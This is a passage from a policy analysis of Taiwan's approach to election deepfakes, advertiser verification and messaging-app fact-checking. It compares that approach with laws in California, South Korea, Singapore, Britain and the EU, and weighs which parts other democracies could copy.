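Some experts think that counting votes misses the purpose of disinformation. They told Chew that it can erode trust in democracy even if it doesn't directly influence how people vote, and that it can take the form of fake support. In October 2026, for example, posters that seemed to support Shen and Chiang embarrassed them. In the middle of the month, posters praising Shen extravagantly appeared across Facebook fan pages, and a city councillor from the New Party, a small party allied with the KMT, implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Later that month, Chiang's office went to the police about a film-style poster that showed him as a gunman eliminating three "evils", including Shen.

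Nobody has established who made either poster, and overexcited fans could have produced both. Still, the content and timing of false stories give some evidence of motive. An operator seeking votes would probably favour one side and concentrate on close races, while one seeking to spread doubt would attack both sides, target the voting process and continue after the polls close. The material linked to China in 2026 fits the first pattern better, since the videos mocked the DPP and treated some KMT candidates kindly. The vote-rigging claims of 2024 fit the second, because a rumour that appears after the vote cannot change it, but Taiwanese people seem to have written many of them.

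An operator trying to win votes could also cause fatigue by accident, so fatigue has to be tested for separately from intent. Low turnout would be one obvious sign. Turnout in Taipei, where the most heavily attacked candidate was running, was 72.13 per cent, the highest of the six largest cities. That is weak evidence against fatigue, because a close race also brings people out.

A better test would follow the same people through a campaign and ask whether they trust elections, avoid the news and still discuss politics with people who disagree. Taiwan's Election and Democratization Study (TEDS) is a model for this. Its interviewers questioned 3,047 people in the three weeks before the January 2024 vote and reached 1,520 of them again in the ten days after. They asked about candidates, parties, voting and, after the election, the state of Taiwan's democracy.

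This design would be much more useful if it included TikTok in its social media question and asked whether people had seen particular stories. The question listed ten services, including LINE, Facebook and YouTube, but interviewers could record TikTok only under "other". Adding a few invented stories would show how many people claim to remember things that never circulated. The harder problem is that half the participants did not take part in the second interview. People who have grown tired of politics are probably the most likely to refuse, so the survey could miss the fatigue it was meant to detect.

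Warnings about fakes may also cause distrust. Taiwanese voters hear from police, parties and the news that fakes are everywhere, and 94 per cent of people in the university survey considered the impact of misinformation serious. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a fake video, a police warning about fakes, or neither, and then ask them how much they trust the vote count and a genuine recording of a politician. If the warning reduced trust in the genuine recording as much as the fake did, the police would do better to teach people how to check a clip than to tell them how many fakes there are.

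## Which parts of Taiwan's approach could other democracies copy?

Advertiser verification is the easiest part of Taiwan's approach for other democracies to copy, because it depends more on the size of the fines than on local politics. Volunteer fact-checking should also transfer fairly well, especially to countries where most people use one messaging app. The election deepfake rules would be the hardest to copy. They rely on people trusting a police laboratory, American judges have blocked similar laws, and candidates in Taiwan have barely used them.

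### Removing election deepfakes

In Taiwan, a platform must remove a deepfake within two days once the police have certified it as fake and the candidate has asked for its removal. Lawmakers elsewhere have given the decision to other people.

| Law | Who can start the process | Who decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Article 51-3 | The candidate shown | Police laboratory | In force; first known requests in autumn 2026 |
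| California, AB 2839 | Candidates, election officials, anyone who received the clip | A court | Blocked; appeal pending |
| California, AB 2655 | Any user who reports the post | The platform | Blocked; appeal pending |
| South Korea | The election commission | The election commission | In force; more than 10,000 deletion requests in 2026 |
| Singapore | Usually the candidate shown | The returning officer, who runs the election | In force since April 2025 |

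California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued within minutes. In July he had published a parody in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The social network X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued.

Federal judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025. He struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms deal with deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Lin explains that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez granted summary judgment against AB 2839 on free-speech grounds.

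The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists the judge's reasons. California had "jump[ed] to complete censorship" instead of relying on fact-checking and counter-speech. It had let people sue over deepfakes that had not harmed them, and it could not say whether Kohls's own video was illegal. A mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". The order protects only the plaintiffs, but Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge in Montana reached a similar conclusion in September 2026.

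Taiwan's rule avoids some of these problems, since only the person shown in a clip can use it, and a laboratory must first find the clip fake. But it still makes removal the first remedy, and its test of whether a clip is convincing is about as vague as California's. An American state would also run into Section 230, however good the forensic evidence. It could still copy the forensic service, though. A public laboratory that examined clips within a day and published its findings would add information without removing anyone's speech, and platforms could then act under their own rules.

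Taiwan's rule has not faced a constitutional challenge, but almost nobody has used it, so the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that it would survive one. Lin notes that Taiwan took much of its free-speech doctrine from American constitutional law, which suggests that Taiwan's judges might share some of Mendez's doubts.

South Korea adopted a much broader ban, under which nobody may make or distribute realistic AI-generated campaign material for 90 days before a vote. At other times, such material needs a label. When the law passed in December 2023, the maximum penalty was seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Lawmakers had first leaned towards allowing labelled AI material. They changed course after a committee member argued that fake videos were hard to define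 and easy to abuse, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports.

South Korea's election commission looks for violations itself instead of waiting for candidates to complain, using a team of 440 people and a detection program called Aegis. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before the local elections, it had asked for the deletion of 8,832 posts. A week later the total was 10,319, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. A procedure like Taiwan's, which requires a police report for each clip, could hardly keep up with more than 200 new requests a day.

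The Korean ban also catches material that does little harm. One well-known case was an AI picture of a man who resembled a candidate, shown from behind carrying shopping through a market. Supporters who make flattering images complain to the commission about interference. *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026) reports that police investigated 87 people over deepfakes in that election and referred 26 to prosecutors, or about one referral for every 400 posts the commission wanted deleted. Many makers may have been impossible to find, but the ratio also suggests that most of the posts were not serious crimes.

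Singapore's law is closer to Taiwan's but works much faster. It covers realistic fakes of candidates, including those made without AI, from the formal start of an election until the polls close, according to the digital ministry's summary, *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (MDDI, 2024). The candidate declares online that the clip is false, and can lose their seat for lying in the declaration. The returning officer's team carries out its own technical check. The government expects platforms to comply within hours of an order.

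Like Taiwan's police certificate, that penalty helps stop candidates from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. But Singapore's penalty mostly burdens candidates who lie, while Taiwan's procedure makes every candidate wait. In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) also promised that the public would be told about each order. People whose posts are taken down can appeal to the returning officer and then ask a court to review the decision. A democracy adopting Taiwan's procedure would do well to add Singapore's declaration and appeal.

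The number of orders Singapore issued in its May 2025 election is not readily available. Teo said afterwards that most AI-generated content in that campaign had been light-hearted, according to Marketing-Interactive. The law may have deterred more serious fakes, or few people may have wanted to make them.

Each of these systems needs people to trust whoever makes the decision. In Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, a public official decides. That model would be riskier in countries where power regularly changes hands and officials have party loyalties.

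Trust in South Korea's election officials has come into question. In November 2026, a Seoul court approved the arrest of a regional election official whom investigators suspect of hiding and forging a vote count sheet in the June elections. The court rejected warrants for seven others, three from the national commission and four from regional ones, according to The Korea Times' *1 election official arrested in alleged vote count manipulation case* (2026). The accusations concern turnout and counting records, not deepfakes, but the national commission also decides which posts to remove, and voters who doubt its figures have little reason to accept those decisions.

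### Verifying advertisers

Taiwan borrowed part of the design of its online fraud law from Britain, which legislated first. But Taiwan has required platforms to verify advertisers since January 2025, while Britain's rules are still a draft. Ofcom, the regulator, consulted on them between July and October 2026 (Ofcom, *Consultation*, 2026). The draft recommends that platforms verify account holders before letting them advertise (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications closes consultation on proposed Fraudulent Advertising Code of Practice*, 2026). Ofcom plans to publish its final statement by mid-2027 (PPC Land, *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*, 2026).

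The European Union has put more of the burden on banks. Under a deal on payment services, a bank must refund customers tricked by someone posing as its employee. The bank can recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A Taiwanese victim has to sue the platform personally. The European system is easier on victims, but it guarantees refunds for only one kind of scam. People who fall for a fake celebrity's investment advice may have to show that their bank took inadequate precautions.

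The European rules also have a narrower check on advertisers, since only those selling financial services must show the largest platforms that they have permission. Taiwan tried something similar in 2023, when it ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of Reuters' investigation into Meta's internal documents, Meta asked for more time, and regulators dissatisfied with its progress extended the duty to all advertisers the following year. A rule for financial advertisers alone also misses fake fruit sellers, and a gang can try to disguise an investment scam as something else.

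European lawmakers in the economic affairs committee approved the EU's revised payment services rules on 5 May 2026 (MLex, *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers*, 2026). The rules should apply about 21 months after official publication, according to the consultancy Ecovis (*RegRally Insights*, 2026), which means around February 2028 at the earliest.

The technical obstacles to verifying advertisers are small. Meta's documents indicate that it could verify all advertisers in any country within six weeks. Its main objection was the cost. It estimated that verification would cost roughly US$2 billion worldwide, and that turning advertisers away would lose it up to 4.8 per cent of its total revenue, or nearly US$8 billion a year based on 2024 revenue.

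Taiwan got around this objection with fines for each advertisement. Regulators told Meta that it would be fined US$180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Reuters' figures imply that Meta earned about US$1.9 billion a year from advertising in Taiwan, so fines for around 10,500 such advertisements would have equalled a year's revenue. At the 2024 peak, the digital ministry's weekly scan found more than seven times as many high-risk investment advertisements. Meta paid only about US$590,000 in fines in 2025, for four violations, and the threat of fines seems to have mattered much more than the fines themselves.

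A small country can therefore have leverage over Meta, as Taiwan did while providing only about 1 per cent of its revenue. But Meta's staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying the law. They chose to comply because the market was still worth keeping. In a much poorer country, where advertising brings in little, the company might prefer to withdraw, and people who run their businesses through Facebook would suffer most.

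Advertiser verification becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it, because countries without it receive some of the fraud that others keep out. In notes prepared for Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, staff warned that regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Staff planned to announce voluntary verification of all advertisers in 2025, but the company's leaders cancelled the plan.

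Foreign governments should be careful with the more enthusiastic accounts of Taiwan's results. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, told Melbourne Asia Review that "there are no deep fake ads anymore" on Taiwanese Facebook or YouTube. But the digital ministry's percentages from late 2025 imply that thousands of scam advertisements a week remained.

### Fact-checking in a messaging app

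Private chats are a gap in all the deepfake laws above. A Korean election official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission struggles to find fakes in group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Singapore deliberately exempts private conversations, although Teo said large groups anyone can join would not count as private.

Cofacts can check messages from private chats because users forward doubtful ones to its chatbot. Nobody has to read other people's conversations or break an app's encryption, and the project needs no new law or police powers. It mainly needs a widely used app that permits chatbots. South Korea seems particularly suitable because KakaoTalk is about as dominant there as LINE is in Taiwan. Where people divide their conversations among four or five apps, a project would have to build and advertise several chatbots.

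Cofacts's reliance on volunteers is harder to copy because it grew out of g0v, a Taiwanese community of programmers who build public-interest software in their spare time. A country without such a community could pay staff instead, as in India, where employees of fact-checking organisations answer tip lines on WhatsApp. Paid staff should improve the weakest replies, but they raise the problem of funding again, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has already ended its payments to fact-checkers in the United States.

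Melbourne Asia Review reports that Tang also speaks well of Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Cofacts publishes a volunteer's reply at once, so a foreign version might borrow X's rule to guard against partisan replies. But the rule needs many raters, so a small project that used it would leave many messages unanswered.

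### Who has borrowed from Taiwan?

The clearest case is Thailand, where civic groups launched Cofact in 2020 using the model and open-source software of Taiwan's Cofacts. LINE is the main messaging app in both countries, so the Thai groups didn't have to adapt the idea to a different kind of service. The example does not show how well Cofacts would work in a country that relies on other apps.

Evidence that other countries have borrowed from Taiwan's laws is hard to find. When Singapore's parliament debated its deepfake bill in October 2024, Minister Josephine Teo mentioned South Korea and Brazil as comparisons but not Taiwan, although Taiwan's law was older than South Korea's. South Korean lawmakers had discussed California's law, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Few governments have formal relations with Taiwan, so some may have studied its laws without saying so. Singapore and Taiwan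 both require advertiser verification, but this doesn't show that either copied the other.

Taiwan has borrowed from other democracies more visibly than they have from it. It drew on Britain for its Fraud Act and on the European Union for its abandoned 2022 platform bill. The bill's failure shows that a law accepted in one democracy can arouse memories of censorship in another.

### Reasons for caution

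The strongest objection to copying the deepfake rules concerns Taiwan's police, who certify election deepfakes and also visited an opposition video-maker over a satire of the president. According to Lin, the Presidential Office said parody was protected but unauthorised use of a voice was not. In a country with weaker courts, a government could use that distinction against most comedians who imitate its leaders.

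Moving the laboratory out of the police would reduce this danger. A university or an independent agency could examine the clips and publish its methods, and a judge could decide whether a clip was satire. The change would slow the process somewhat, and a small country may not have enough forensic experts outside the police.

Taiwan's parties also disagree about how serious the threat from China is. After the 2024 election, most DPP supporters but few KMT supporters thought Chinese interference had been serious. Fraud is less divisive because gangs steal from supporters of every party. An opposition-controlled legislature passed the Fraud Act in 2024 and strengthened it in 2025. This is another reason to expect other democracies to copy advertiser verification more easily than rules about political speech.

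Enforcing verification could cause trade problems, because Meta and Google are American companies and a government that fines them heavily may end up in a dispute with Washington. There is no readily available evidence that any trading partner pressured Taiwan over the Fraud Act. The companies' lobbying is much better documented. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", coordinated with Google, and then told colleagues that the final text added no new commitments. Hong Kong's regulators said they lacked the power to require verification.

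Larger markets should expect more resistance. Meta estimated that possible rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to US$9.3 billion. Taiwan's fines may have been too small to cause a diplomatic argument, but a country that copied the law and fined Meta hundreds of millions of dollars might cause one.

The election rules also leave out ordinary citizens. The student in the altered footage of the Tainan scooter accident could complain to the police or the platforms but could not use Article 51-3. Candidates have the strongest right to get a fake removed, even though a party, a press officer and access to reporters already give them more ways to answer it.

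Teo defended a similar limit in Singapore. Members of parliament asked why the law would not cover fakes of celebrities who seemed to endorse a candidate, and Teo replied that it was unclear how influential a person would have to be and who would decide. This is a good argument against protecting only "influential" people, but not against letting anyone request an examination of a fake of themselves. Because that rule would bring many requests, a country could start with clips that accuse a private person of a crime or serious misconduct. For these clips, a delay does the most damage and the public has the least need to see the clip before the examination is finished.
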